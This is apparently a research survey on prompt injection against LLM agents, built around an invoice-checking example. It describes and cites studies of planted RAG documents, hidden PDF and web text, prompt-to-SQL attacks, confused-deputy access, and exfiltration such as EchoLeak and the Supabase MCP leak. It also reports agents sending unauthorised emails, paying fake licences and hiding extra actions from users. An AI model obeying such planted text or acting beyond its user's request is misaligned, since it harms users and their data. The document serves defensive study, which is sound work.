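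Harlow Paper may therefore set the amount of its own bill. If it changes the amount from 1,860 to 2,000 and the agent pays, this counts as ordinary data manipulation under the rule. If a line in the newsletter leads the agent to pay 2,000, the same payment counts as an attack, because the publisher has no say over Harlow Paper's bill. Participants' influence is also limited. In one MetaPI task, a user asks an agent to request shares of a dinner bill from friends who have not paid. One friend, Stephen, is a participant because his payment note shows that he has paid, but his note may not raise Jamie's share from $31 to $300.

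The paper's résumé examples show how the rule differs from a search for commands. Candidates have the authority to describe their own qualifications, so one may write that they are an expert in AI security. They exceed that authority if they write that the recruiter should hire them, or that the human resources department has already approved the hire, with a reference number added. The claim of approval is phrased as a fact and contains no command, but candidates have no authority to approve a hire.

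In practice, MetaPI uses an LLM to apply the rule and instructs it to use a simpler test, which is whether the author could have got the same result just by changing something that was theirs to change. A recipe site can change its recipes, but no change to a recipe would settle which payment method the user uses, so the test gives the right answer where the formula above doesn't. The test has to be read narrowly, because a candidate might also get hired by exaggerating their experience, and on a loose reading the hiring decision would then be under the candidate's control.

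### Hard cases

Installation instructions are difficult because the user wants the agent to follow commands that someone else wrote. Chang and colleagues show that when a document contains a sentence about sending a report to an address, that sentence is content if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. They also describe a published attack in which a user asked Claude to follow a set-up guide in a PDF that included a harmful command disguised as a step.

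The owner-authority rule gives reasonable answers in clear cases. The author of a set-up guide may decide how to install their software, but may not have the agent copy the user's private files. Many real guides fall between these cases because they include steps that change system settings or install a background service. The user may have agreed to those steps without knowing about them. The defence by He and colleagues excludes the most extreme version of this problem, in which a user asks an agent to complete a to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. The attacker only needs to add an item to the list.

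Chang and colleagues stress that trusting a source does not authorise every instruction in it, and point to an attack that hid a command in a set of agent instructions from a legitimate collection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares the situation with web browsers, which routinely load code from other sites. Browsers restrict what that code may do, so they don't have to determine whether its author meant well. The equivalent for an agent following a set-up guide would be permission to write to one folder and nothing else. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because a browser can usually identify the address a script came from, while the origin of an instruction in an agent's context is often hard to establish.

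When a document has several authors, it can be unclear who owns each part. MetaPI's segments work well for an inbox, where each email has its own sender, but less well for a scanned invoice with a typed note at the bottom that reads "Approved, pay this week." If a manager at the company added the note, it can legitimately determine when the agent pays. If Harlow Paper added it, it is a false approval, much like the one in the résumé. The words are the same in both cases, and a PDF does not usually record who typed which line. Bank details have the same problem. A supplier is entitled to change its own account number and a forger who intercepts the invoice is not, but the agent sees only the new number.

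A false claim can also be within the owner's authority. Harlow Paper might charge 1,860 after agreeing to 1,680, or send the same bill twice. Neither is an injection under MetaPI's rule, and Wang and colleagues give a duplicated bill as an example of what a biller may do. A supplier isn't entitled to be paid twice, so the rule makes more sense if "authority" means control over what one's own document contains. A supplier can send a second bill whether or not anyone owes the money. The rule identifies a particular kind of attack on agents, and an output that passes it may still be dishonest.

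The rule is less clear when an author gets an acceptable result by unusual means. Chang and colleagues give the example of a $500 invoice with a planted instruction to report the total as $50, which they count as an injection. If the biller planted the instruction, MetaPI's test suggests that it isn't one, because the biller could have produced the same summary by charging $50. But a person who opened the invoice would see $500 while the agent reported $50, and a test based only on the outcome for the agent misses that deception.

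### When nobody can tell who has authority

All of this assumes that someone can work out who wrote a piece of text and what they may decide. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that an agent often can't. They describe an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The agent should process the refund only if the approval is real. A defence that ignores every such claim also blocks genuine requests.

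They turn this into an informal impossibility argument and prove the part that they can state mathematically. An agent observes some evidence that it has verified and some claims that it can't verify. Suppose that two situations produce the same observation, but the refund is appropriate in one and the result of an attack in the other. Whatever policy the agent follows, it must approve the refund with the same probability $p$ in both. It then carries out the attack with probability $p$ and refuses the genuine request with probability $1-p$. The two probabilities add to 1, so the agent can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other.

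Whether such pairs of situations exist depends on what a particular agent can check, and the proof doesn't establish that they always do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect the problem to become more common as agents work with less supervision, and their experiments suggest that current models already handle authority badly. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, with a claim of authority in one version and a neutral request in the other. Two injection detectors that were given only the emails could barely distinguish the versions, scoring between 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This is unsurprising, because permission depends partly on what the user asked for, which the detectors weren't given.

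In the same study, Llama 3.3 70B often sent replies when its user had asked only for a summary. It replied to 54% of the emails with a false claim of authority and 50% of the neutral ones, so the false claims added little to the much larger problem of the model not keeping to its task. More elaborate claims worked better. When an attacking model revised its emails over repeated attempts, often inventing an earlier message from the user, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios.

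One reply is to give the agent more evidence to check. Cryptographic signatures can prove who sent a message, and the company's own records can show whether the department head approved the refund. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept both methods but point out that each covers only some of the claims an attacker could make.

Users can also state the limits of a task in advance. In 100 further scenarios with no attacker, a colleague's email contained one request that the agent had permission to carry out and one that it did not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the forbidden request in 6% of them, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user added one sentence saying that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

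If doubt remains, the agent can ask the user. In the system from Zingrillo and colleagues, the planning model does this before it fixes the plan if permission depends on a condition that only untrusted content could establish. But questions take up the user's time, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that people sometimes approve requests they don't understand.

These measures reduce the number of unclear cases but don't eliminate them. Many cases were clear from the start. For example, a newsletter's publisher has no say over what the company pays Harlow Paper, and uncertainty about refund approvals doesn't change that. How to handle the remaining unclear cases depends on the purpose. MetaPI keeps a proposed attack in its benchmark when its LLM judge can't determine whether the attack exceeds the owner's authority. That is acceptable for a test, but an agent that treated every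 doubtful claim as an attack would refuse genuine refunds.

### Errors, false data and injected instructions

Harlow Paper's total of 1,860 could be wrong because a clerk swapped two digits or because the company overcharged on purpose. Either way, the agent receives the same number, makes the same calls and reports the same difference of 180, and the counterfactual test gives the same result. The cases differ in whether someone meant to mislead and in whether the matter was theirs to decide.

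| What the invoice contains | Intended to mislead? | Harlow Paper's to settle? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A total of 1,860, typed by mistake for 1,680 | No | Yes | Honest error |
| A total of 1,860, when the agreed price was 1,680 | Yes | Yes | False data |
| An invented statement that the finance director has waived the ledger check | Yes | No | An injection by MetaPI's rule, though it contains no command |
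| A planted request to email the ledger to an outsider | Yes | No | Injected instruction |

Whether the invented waiver counts as an injection depends on the definition. If an injection has to contain an instruction, the waiver is only false data. By MetaPI's rule it is an injection, because Harlow Paper is trying to settle something that belongs to the finance director. In one of MetaPI's own test cases, text in a merchant's product listing, written as a correction to the customer's address record, similarly led an agent to send the order to an attacker's address. A merchant may set a product's name and price but not the customer's address. Wang and colleagues conclude that separating instructions from data isn't enough, because an agent can treat a value purely as data and still take it from someone who had no right to supply it.

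Authority is also more useful to an agent than intent, which it usually can't observe. A clerk at Harlow Paper might believe that the finance director had waived the check. The statement would then be a mistake rather than an attack, but the agent still shouldn't skip the check because of it. The agent needs a second source for the invoice total, and the ledger provides one whether the clerk made a mistake or the company lied. Checking the total doesn't prevent harm from the request to email the ledger, which would be just as harmful on an invoice with the correct total.

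## Influence while retrieving a document and extracting a value

In the Harlow Paper check, the agent first calls `get_invoice` and takes two values, S-1042 and 1,860, from the returned text. This is simple if the company keeps its invoices in an orderly database. If the invoices are files in a shared folder, the tool has to search the folder, choose a file and convert it to text before the model can read either value. Harlow Paper, anyone else who can add files to the folder, and the developers of the search and the converter can all affect which values the model gets.

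### How a search decides what the model reads

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called a retriever finds relevant text and a model answers from it. The model writes a query, such as "latest invoice Harlow Paper". The retriever scores every passage in the collection against the query and returns the best few. A converter turns each file into plain text, usually when the company first adds the file to its search index.

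Many retrievers compare texts by meaning, not by exact words. They turn the query $q$ and each passage $d$ into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and multiply the two lists together to get a score:

$$s(q,d) = E(q) \cdot E(d)$$

The retriever returns the $k$ highest-scoring passages, where $k$ is often five or ten. The score measures how closely a passage resembles the query, not whether it is true, recent or written by Harlow Paper. Even including the word "latest" in the query won't bring the newest invoice to the top unless the tool also sorts by date.

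| Stage | What it decides | Who can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Query | What the retriever looks for | The user, the model, and the author of any text already in the context |
| Ranking | Which passages the model receives | Anyone who can add or edit documents, or publish a web page |
| Download | Which version of a web page the agent gets | The site's operator and the companies that deliver its pages |
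| Conversion | Which words and figures in a file become text | The file's author and the developer who chose the converter |

### Planted documents

An attacker who can't alter the ranking software can still write a document for it to find. *ToxicRAG* (2026), a study of such attacks, points out that the retriever has to return the document and the model then has to adopt its claim. The chance of success is therefore a product:

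$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{adopted} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

A forged invoice that names Harlow Paper and carries a recent date would probably do well on the first factor, since it resembles the query as closely as a real invoice does. The forger also needs a way to get it into the collection. *ShieldRAG* (2026) describes such access as realistic where outsiders contribute documents or nobody controls the collection closely. One example would be a company that automatically files every invoice emailed to its accounts address.

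PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues, was the first systematic attack of this kind. Korn (2026) explains in *Architecture Matters* that it planted five documents for each target question in systems that retrieved five, and produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. But if all five retrieved documents are planted, the model has no conflicting evidence to weigh. A later attack, CorruptRAG, planted only one document per question and still succeeded at least 95% of the time on one standard set of questions. Its developers tested it only on the simplest systems, which search once and answer once.

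Korn compared four system designs, all running GPT-5-mini, on a collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. The test used 921 questions for which an ordinary search already found the right evidence. Each planted document gave a false answer and dismissed the sources that disagreed with it as outdated. In the simplest system, the attack succeeded on 81.9% of the questions that the system otherwise answered correctly. In a system where the model wrote programs to examine all the passages on a topic, it succeeded on 24.4%. Both systems answered about 92% of the questions correctly without planted documents.

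The gap shows that a planted document's success depends heavily on the system around the model. The better system both read more passages and examined them with code, so it is less clear which of these helped. Having several copies of the model debate the evidence also had a drawback. Korn's version of that design, which differed somewhat from the original, failed to answer 41.4% of the questions even without an attack.

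The invoice task is harder to protect than a question answered from Wikipedia. Many passages may confirm a well-known fact, but only one document states the total of Harlow Paper's latest invoice. The other invoices in the folder record other purchases, so a forged one wouldn't contradict any of them, and an agent that read more of the folder might still not detect the forgery.

Checking the document's style is also unlikely to reveal that an attacker wrote it. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which proposes a defence, notes that attackers write these documents to be fluent and plausible, so a check of the text alone relies on something the attacker controls. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists other defences, including controls on where documents come from, applied before anyone searches for them. For the invoice, that could mean recording which email address sent the file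 or which employee uploaded it.

### Text that a person can't see

Even when an agent retrieves the right document, the model can receive different text from what a person would read. In a browser, a web page's styling rules can hide a block of text, shrink it to a single pixel or colour it white on a white background. A typical text extractor ignores these rules and keeps the words.

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested this with a fake council page about bin collections. The page contained six instructions to AI assistants, five hidden from readers and one in a visible note. The extractor dropped the two in a code comment and an image description. It passed on the other four as ordinary page text, although three of them were invisible in a browser. Saxton then asked about the bins through three routes, including an agent that could run commands and send email. All three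 gave the right answer, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. The test covered only one page on one person's home system. Saxton still relies on restrictions outside the model, because a differently worded page might succeed.

A PDF can display one word while software extracts a different one from it. The file stores a code for each character, and the font determines what shape a viewer draws for that code. A separate table maps each code to a letter so that people can search and copy the text. The PDF standard doesn't require the shape and the letter to match.

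Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, identified 25 ways a PDF's extracted text can differ from its visible page. They tested these methods on 16 PDF-processing tools and on seven commercial LLM services with models available in March 2026. Each service was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of the methods. Liu and Ming counted a method as working on a service if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, but in tests where the document altered a short answer, 96 of the 100 working combinations of method and service succeeded at least eight times in ten. When they removed the mismatch from each document and changed nothing else, the false claim or answer didn't appear in any of 1,260 runs.

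These test documents contained a false claim or a false answer but no instructions, and the models reported the false content as written. Exposure depended mostly on the software that converted the PDF, so the same model could be exposed through one product and not through another.

Spreadsheets can produce this kind of mismatch without an attacker. A cell might store 1,000,000 but be formatted to display it in thousands, as $1,000. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, found that six of seven common spreadsheet extractors returned the stored number. In October 2026, Li tried a file built this way on four chat assistants and four coding agents. It misled each of them at least nine times in ten, except Google's coding agent, Antigravity. Among 917 real spreadsheets from public sources, 7% had a format that materially changed a displayed value. In an honest spreadsheet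 labelled "thousands", the stored number may well be correct, so the mismatch alone doesn't show which figure to trust.

A developer can avoid many of these mismatches by turning each page into an image for the model to read. Li estimates that this costs about a hundred times as much as extracting the text. It may also be hard to tell when a product uses images. Liu and Ming found one web service that passed the hidden text to the model for longer PDFs but not for short ones, possibly because it switched to text extraction for the longer ones.

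Hidden text can also be a problem when it looks like an ordinary part of the document. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes giving Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with five printed problems and a sixth that existed only in the PDF's invisible text. Both assistants noticed that the sixth problem wasn't on the printed page, and both solved it anyway. Neither complied with a more unusual hidden request for a cryptographic signature. Each assistant was run only once on each version of the quiz, so the test can't show how often this happens. But it suggests why an extra charge in an invoice's hidden text might be more effective than a command. The user has asked the agent to read charges, so one more gives the model little reason for suspicion.

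### What researchers have found on live websites

Researchers have also looked for planted instructions on real websites. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for known injection phrases and checked the matches partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387.

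The largest group of these injections, 8,894, was meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by asking for nonsense output. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material from automated reuse, and 3,096 were meant to reveal whether a visitor was a bot. Only 13 were meant to obtain secret data. Site operators had introduced about 81% of the injections in the crawl, while fewer than 2% were in comments and other contributions from users.

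About 70% of the injections were in places that a browser never displays, and slightly more than half were in the technical headers that accompany a page. A converter that keeps only the page's text would discard those headers and prevent many of the injections from reaching a model.

Khodayari and colleagues measured how often models obeyed 100 of the injections. They asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained these injections, supplying each page in four formats.

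| Format of the page | Followed the injection | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The low figures for HTML and raw responses are partly misleading because those inputs were often too long for the model to process. Few runs failed with the snapshot or plain text, so comparing those two is fairer. The model was more than three times as likely to obey an injection in plain text as in the snapshot. Khodayari and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the page's structure, which would have let the model tell that the text was hidden. Converting a page to plain text can therefore make an injection more effective, even if the converter adds nothing to the injected text.

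Keyword searches like this one miss unusual wording and languages other than English, so the true number is higher. The number may also be growing. Google scanned several versions of the same public archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, although it didn't publish the counts. Most of what it saw was unsophisticated, and much of it looked like pranks or experiments.

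*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a report by the security company Zscaler, describes two campaigns that filled pages with search keywords to raise their ranking and hid text in them to influence the model. One used a fake documentation site for a programming library, which told agents that they needed to buy a $3 licence. Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, ran it on the site with 26 models, and found that four of them paid. None of the four is among the leading models now, and the report doesn't show that any real user's agent paid.

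The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Without the genuine site for comparison, one of the 26 models Zscaler tested accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and a different model accepted it when it appeared alone. When Zscaler gave the models the genuine site, none judged the fake legitimate. This suggests that a company should store its suppliers' contact details rather than have an agent infer them from search results.

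A single crawl can't reveal whether a site shows one page to people and another to AI agents. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) looked for this by requesting the same pages twice, once as an ordinary browser and once under the name of an AI agent. In their main sample of 4,705 popular sites, 21% refused requests made under the name of ChatGPT's page fetcher and about 5% returned altered content, though many of the altered pages were versions served to any bot. Only four sites added text addressed to AI systems that they didn't send to browsers. Three of these offered technical documentation or a note for AI readers, and the fourth, a major news publisher, inserted a bank's sponsored copy.

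For most agents, then, a refusal is a more likely problem than a secret page. When Chen and colleagues had models answer from a refusal page, nearly all the answers differed materially from those based on the real page. The refusals depended largely on whether a site could verify the visitor's identity. Anthropic's own page fetcher received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to the researchers' imitation of it.

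### Turning a page into a field

Once the agent has the text, something has to extract the values. In the original example, the agent's own model reads the whole invoice and copies S-1042 into its next call. Alternatively, a developer can give the job to a separate extraction tool. The tool sends the invoice text to a second model together with a schema that lists the wanted fields, and the second model fills them in. Ordinary software checks that the reply fits the schema, and the agent's model receives only this:

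```json
{"document_type": "invoice", "supplier_id": "S-1042", "total": 1860}
```

Some defences reduce every tool output to extracted fields before the agent's model reads it. How much this protects the agent depends on what the fields can hold.

| Format | Example | Number of possible values | What an attacker can pass through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | A summary of the invoice | No practical limit | Instructions, false claims and false figures |
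| Text of up to 60 characters | The supplier's name | About $10^{118}$ | A short instruction or a false name |
| Whole number below a million | The total | 1,000,000 | A false total |
| The letter S, a hyphen and four digits | The supplier number | 10,000 | Another supplier's number |
| Choice from a fixed list | Invoice, credit note or statement | 3 | The wrong choice |

Even a short text field can carry an injected instruction. The most common injection that Khodayari and colleagues found is about nine words long and would fit into 60 characters. A number field can't hold a sentence, so an instruction on the invoice can't reach the agent's model through it.

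The second model still reads the entire invoice, and an instruction there can affect which number it writes. In the earlier example of a $500 invoice with a planted instruction to report $50, the reply "50" would be valid in any number field. The schema would keep the instruction away from the agent's model but still pass on the number the attacker wanted. The altered answers in Liu and Ming's tests didn't need an instruction, because the extractor had replaced the true value before the model read the text.

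The number of values a field can take is also a poor guide to the harm a false value could do. A field for "approved by a manager" has only two values, yet a false "yes" could release a payment. A false total might have no effect if the agent only compares it with the ledger and reports the difference. A developer therefore has to consider what the agent will do with a field as well as how few values it allows.

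Strict formats can introduce errors. If the schema requires a total and the document has none, the second model has to supply a number, and the agent's model receives it with no sign that it is a guess. A fixed list of document types causes the same problem if it contains only "invoice", "credit note" and "statement" and the file is a delivery note. Allowing "not found" or "none of these" lets the second model report the problem.

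### How the wrong figure can get through

Suppose the agent reports the wrong total for Harlow Paper's latest invoice. The mistake could have happened in any of four places, and the information available to check for it differs in each.

The search may have returned the wrong document, such as last month's invoice or a forgery. A check at this point can compare the supplier's name and the date with the request, and the sender's address with the one the company has on file. It can also test whether several files matched the query. It can't detect a newer invoice that nobody has put in the folder.

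Even when a tool retrieves the right document, it may return the wrong passage. Search tools often divide long files into sections, and a PDF might contain an invoice followed by a statement of account showing last month's total. The passage could also come from text that readers can't see. A check can record which page the figure came from and compare the extracted text with an image of that page. Li's defence, Prism, does much of this checking without an image, by calculating from the file's formatting rules what an Office program would display.

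Even when given the right passage, the second model may choose the wrong field. Harlow Paper's invoice might show 1,550 before tax, 310 in tax and 1,860 in total. All three are whole numbers below a million, so a format check would accept any of them, and a search of the page would find 1,550 even if it were the wrong field. It is more useful for the tool to extract all three figures, so that ordinary software can check that the first two add up to the third.

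Finally, the second model may read the right field correctly and still get a false value, because a clerk mistyped it or someone forged it. If the forger changed all three figures to match, the arithmetic will work. The figure will have the right form and appear on the right page of the right document, so only a second source, such as the ledger or a purchase order, can show that it is wrong. A false supplier number is easier to catch immediately if the company keeps a list of its suppliers. If the invoice has the false number S-1024, the harness will find another company's name in the list and can stop before it queries the ledger.

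## Influence while querying a database and writing the response

In the Harlow Paper check, the agent now has a supplier number and needs the matching ledger entry. How much the invoice can influence that lookup depends on who writes the database query. In the tool described at the start, a developer wrote the query in advance and the model fills in one value. Many database agents let the model write the whole query.

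### A fixed query

Inside `query_ledger`, the developer might have written this:

```sql
SELECT entry_date, amount
FROM ledger
WHERE supplier_id = $1
ORDER BY entry_date DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The `$1` is a parameter, a placeholder that the program fills in when the tool runs. The database compares S-1042 with the supplier numbers in the table and returns the newest matching entry.

This is a parameterised query, the remedy for SQL injection. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) attributes that attack to applications that put user input into a query without validating it properly. Here, if the "number" on an invoice contained SQL, the database would treat it as a supplier number that matches nothing.

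A wrong number can still return another supplier's entry, because passing it as a parameter doesn't check that it's correct. But nothing on the invoice can make this tool open a different table, return a second entry or delete anything.

### A query the model writes

Suppose the company replaces `query_ledger` with `run_sql`, a tool whose only argument is a query. The agent can now answer questions nobody planned for, such as which suppliers' bills have risen fastest this year. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a paper on controlling how data moves through agents, objects to fixed queries because developers would have to predict all the data future tasks will need.

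The invoice can now influence much more, because it is in the context when the model writes the query. A planted line could affect which table the query uses, its conditions, and even whether it reads or deletes data. Parameters don't prevent this, because a query for the payroll table is valid SQL even if the model passes every value in it as a parameter. The attacker's words don't have to reach the database, since the model turns them into a command. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that translate questions into queries, recommends parameters together with read-only access and a check on each generated query. Only the last two limit what a query can do.

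In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) were the first to study this problem closely, and called it prompt-to-SQL injection. They built a job-listing site with a chatbot whose database account could read and change every table. They tried seven attacks on GPT-3.5, 30 times each.

In three of the attacks, someone asked an unrestricted chatbot to delete, change or reveal data. Two more got past written instructions that told the model not to change anything or show other users' records. For the last two, the attacker planted text in a job posting and waited for an innocent user to ask about jobs. One made the chatbot falsely report that there were no jobs. The other, which required an agent that could run several queries in a row, made the chatbot change a third person's email address and then answer the user's question as normal. Every attack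 succeeded in every run, except the "no jobs" attack on the agent version, which worked 60% of the time.

Those models are long out of date, and the unlimited account was a deliberate worst case. The comparison of defences has aged better.

| Defence | Attacks it stopped, out of seven |
|---|---|
| A database account that can only read | The four that changed data |
| Software that rewrites each query to cover only the user's own rows | The two that read other people's records |
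| Loading the user's own data into the prompt in advance | The same two |
| A second LLM that inspects the returned rows | The two that used planted text |

No single defence stopped all seven attacks. Rewriting works well for confidentiality because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. Even if the model queries everyone's email address, the database returns only the user's. Rewriting added about two milliseconds per query. Neither rewriting nor read-only access prevented the false "no jobs" answer, because the chatbot ran a permitted query and received the right rows. The planted text changed only the chatbot's reply to the user. The second LLM detected that attack, but Pedro and colleagues regard this defence as partial because an attacker can try to manipulate the second model too.

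Newer models remain vulnerable. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 3,075 tests on six agents that analyse databases, including commercial services from Databricks and Google. One type of attack planted SQL in a database field that the agent might read before writing its next query. On the open-source agent DB-GPT, the planted SQL had some unauthorised effect in 48% of tests with GPT-5.2, 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 24% with both Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The attack worked in 24% of tests on Google's BigQuery agent and in none on Databricks. Each figure comes from only 25 tests, so small differences mean little, but the Databricks result suggests that the software and policies around a model matter a great deal.

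Both commercial services did much worse when the planted material was a false rule in a document rather than SQL in a field. They followed the document over the database in 80% of tests on Databricks and 84% on BigQuery. In the invoice task, the equivalent would be an agent that correctly fetches 1,680 from the ledger and then adjusts it to follow an instruction in an uploaded note.

### The confused deputy

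A confused deputy is a program that misuses its broad permissions at the request of someone who has fewer. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and choose a file for its debugging output. According to *Confused Deputy*, a set of course slides on the story, the compiler could also update the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not. When a user chose the billing file for the output, the compiler overwrote it. The system had checked whether the compiler had permission to write to the file, but not whether the user did.

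An agent with its own database account can make the same mistake. According to Wang and colleagues, many companies connect an agent through one shared account that can read far more than most users are allowed to. A junior clerk who can't open the payroll table could ask the agent to open it, and the database would check only the shared account's rights. Per-user rights solve this. The harness runs each query under the identity of the person who asked, so the database refuses the clerk's request as it would if the clerk had queried it directly.

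Per-user rights help less against instructions planted in outside text. If the finance director asks about Harlow Paper's invoice, the agent queries the database with the director's rights. A line planted in the invoice can then cause the agent to query the payroll table. The database allows this because it has correctly identified the user as the director, who has access to that table, even though the request came from the invoice.

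| Restriction | What it prevents | What a planted line can still cause |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only account | Changes and deletions | A query on any table the account can read |
| Per-user rights | Access beyond the user's own | A query on anything the user may see, and any change the user may make |
| Fixed query with a parameter | Any query the developer didn't write | A lookup for the wrong supplier |

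Having users pass a capability instead of a file name would fix Hardy's compiler. A capability is a handle that both identifies one file and carries the right to use it, so a user with no right to the billing file would have no handle to pass. An LLM agent is harder to fix because nothing in its context reliably ties each request to the person who made it. In a post for the NCSC, David C calls LLM systems "inherently confusable" for this reason and advises designers to consider the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

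Permissions also apply to one query at a time. Suppose a user is allowed to see total spending but not what the company pays each supplier. The user could ask for the total across all suppliers, then for the total excluding Harlow Paper. Both queries are allowed, and the difference between the answers is what the company pays Harlow Paper. In tests by Wang and colleagues, attacks that combined permitted queries this way succeeded 8% to 44% of the time on the four open-source agents, 12% of the time on BigQuery and never on Databricks.

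A read-only query can also do damage by being slow. In one test, an agent tried to pair every row of one table with every row of another, each with 13.8 million rows, and stopped responding for half an hour. Read-only access doesn't prevent that, so the database also needs a time limit on queries.

### What comes back in the rows

Even the fixed ledger query could return an outsider's words. If it also fetched a payment reference that a clerk had copied from the invoice, the tool's output would include text written by Harlow Paper. The developer can avoid this by having the query return only the date and the amount.

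An agent that writes its own queries may fetch any column, including free text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a design in which the model writes the query and the code for analysing the results but never reads the rows, so instructions in the database can't influence it. The design doesn't keep data confidential, because a chart or a total can still show users something they shouldn't see.

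A model that reads the rows returned by a query can follow instructions planted in them, as General Analysis demonstrated in 2025 using Supabase, a database platform with its own server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Willison (2025) summarises the attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asked the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets, one of which contained instructions to the assistant from an attacker posing as a customer. Cursor then read a private table of access tokens and copied its contents into the ticket, where the attacker could see them.

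The database had row-level security, which limits which rows each user can see, but the assistant's account was exempt from it. In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase denies that its server "bypassed" this protection, arguing that the rules stayed in force and the assistant had higher privileges. Under either description, the attacker could write a ticket but not read the tokens, and the assistant could do both, so it acted as a confused deputy. Supabase also says that no customer has reported a data leak of this kind.

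Supabase's documentation now recommends read-only mode by default, which runs every query as a database user that can't write and disables the other tools that make changes. The assistant in the demonstration could still have read the tokens in this mode, but it couldn't have copied them into the ticket. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode, because the assistant could reveal data in some other way. It had tried adding warnings to query results and using LLMs to detect dangerous content, and found that both reduced the risk without removing it. Its strongest advice is never to connect an agent to live data. A developer building an application can follow that advice, but a company that wants an agent to check its actual ledger can't.

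### The reply as an action

The agent's last step is to write its answer, and displaying that answer can send data to other computers. Many chat applications let a model include an image by writing its web address, and the application fetches the image as soon as it shows the reply. The address can contain extra text, such as a figure from the ledger, and whoever runs the server can read that text in its log. Clicking a link can also send text to the server this way, as can a web tool that opens the address during the task. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, 2026) confirmed the leak through a web tool on ChatGPT, using fictitious personal data.

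EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data through the assistant's reply. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that an attacker only had to send an employee an email containing disguised instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search could retrieve that email along with internal documents. Copilot then wrote confidential details into a web address in its answer, and the employee's application fetched the address without the employee clicking on it.

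Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so someone reviewing its tools might have concluded that it had no way to send data out. It also didn't exceed its permissions. In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) classes EchoLeak mainly as an abuse of capabilities Copilot already had. The attack got past all three of Microsoft's safeguards: a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for links in replies, and a list of sites from which the application could load images.

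The security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft repaired it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The public learned of the flaw in June, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. According to Reddy and Gujral, the changes included removing some links and images from incoming external content and adding an option to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in certain contexts. The option makes Copilot less useful, because Copilot can't answer a question about a supplier's email if it ignores outside messages.

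EchoLeak was probably not the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a commercial AI system, although Reddy and Gujral describe it that way. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists similar demonstrations against ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and other products, starting in April 2023. He notes that the companies fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities quickly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Blocking that route did not stop the models from following planted instructions.

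### When the reply hides what happened

A user who gets a sensible answer has little reason to suspect that the agent did anything else. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, measured how often an attack succeeds without leaving any sign in the reply. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, and tested 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's. They counted a successful attack as covert if the reply didn't reveal the extra action, and as overt if it did. The attack success rate is therefore the sum of the two:

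$$\text{attack success rate} = \text{covert success rate} + \text{overt success rate}$$

GPT-4o judged whether each reply revealed the attack, and the researchers compared its verdicts with those of another model and of people. They ran four existing attacks and a new one designed to stay hidden. With no defence in place, the new attack had these results:

| Model | Attack succeeded | Succeeded with no sign in the reply |
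|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.5% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% |

Between 47% and 80% of the successful attacks were invisible to anyone who read only the reply. That share depends heavily on the attack. One of the existing attacks succeeded on Llama almost as often, in 32.1% of trials, but remained hidden in only 2.6%. Developers therefore can't infer from a high success rate how many attacks users would notice.

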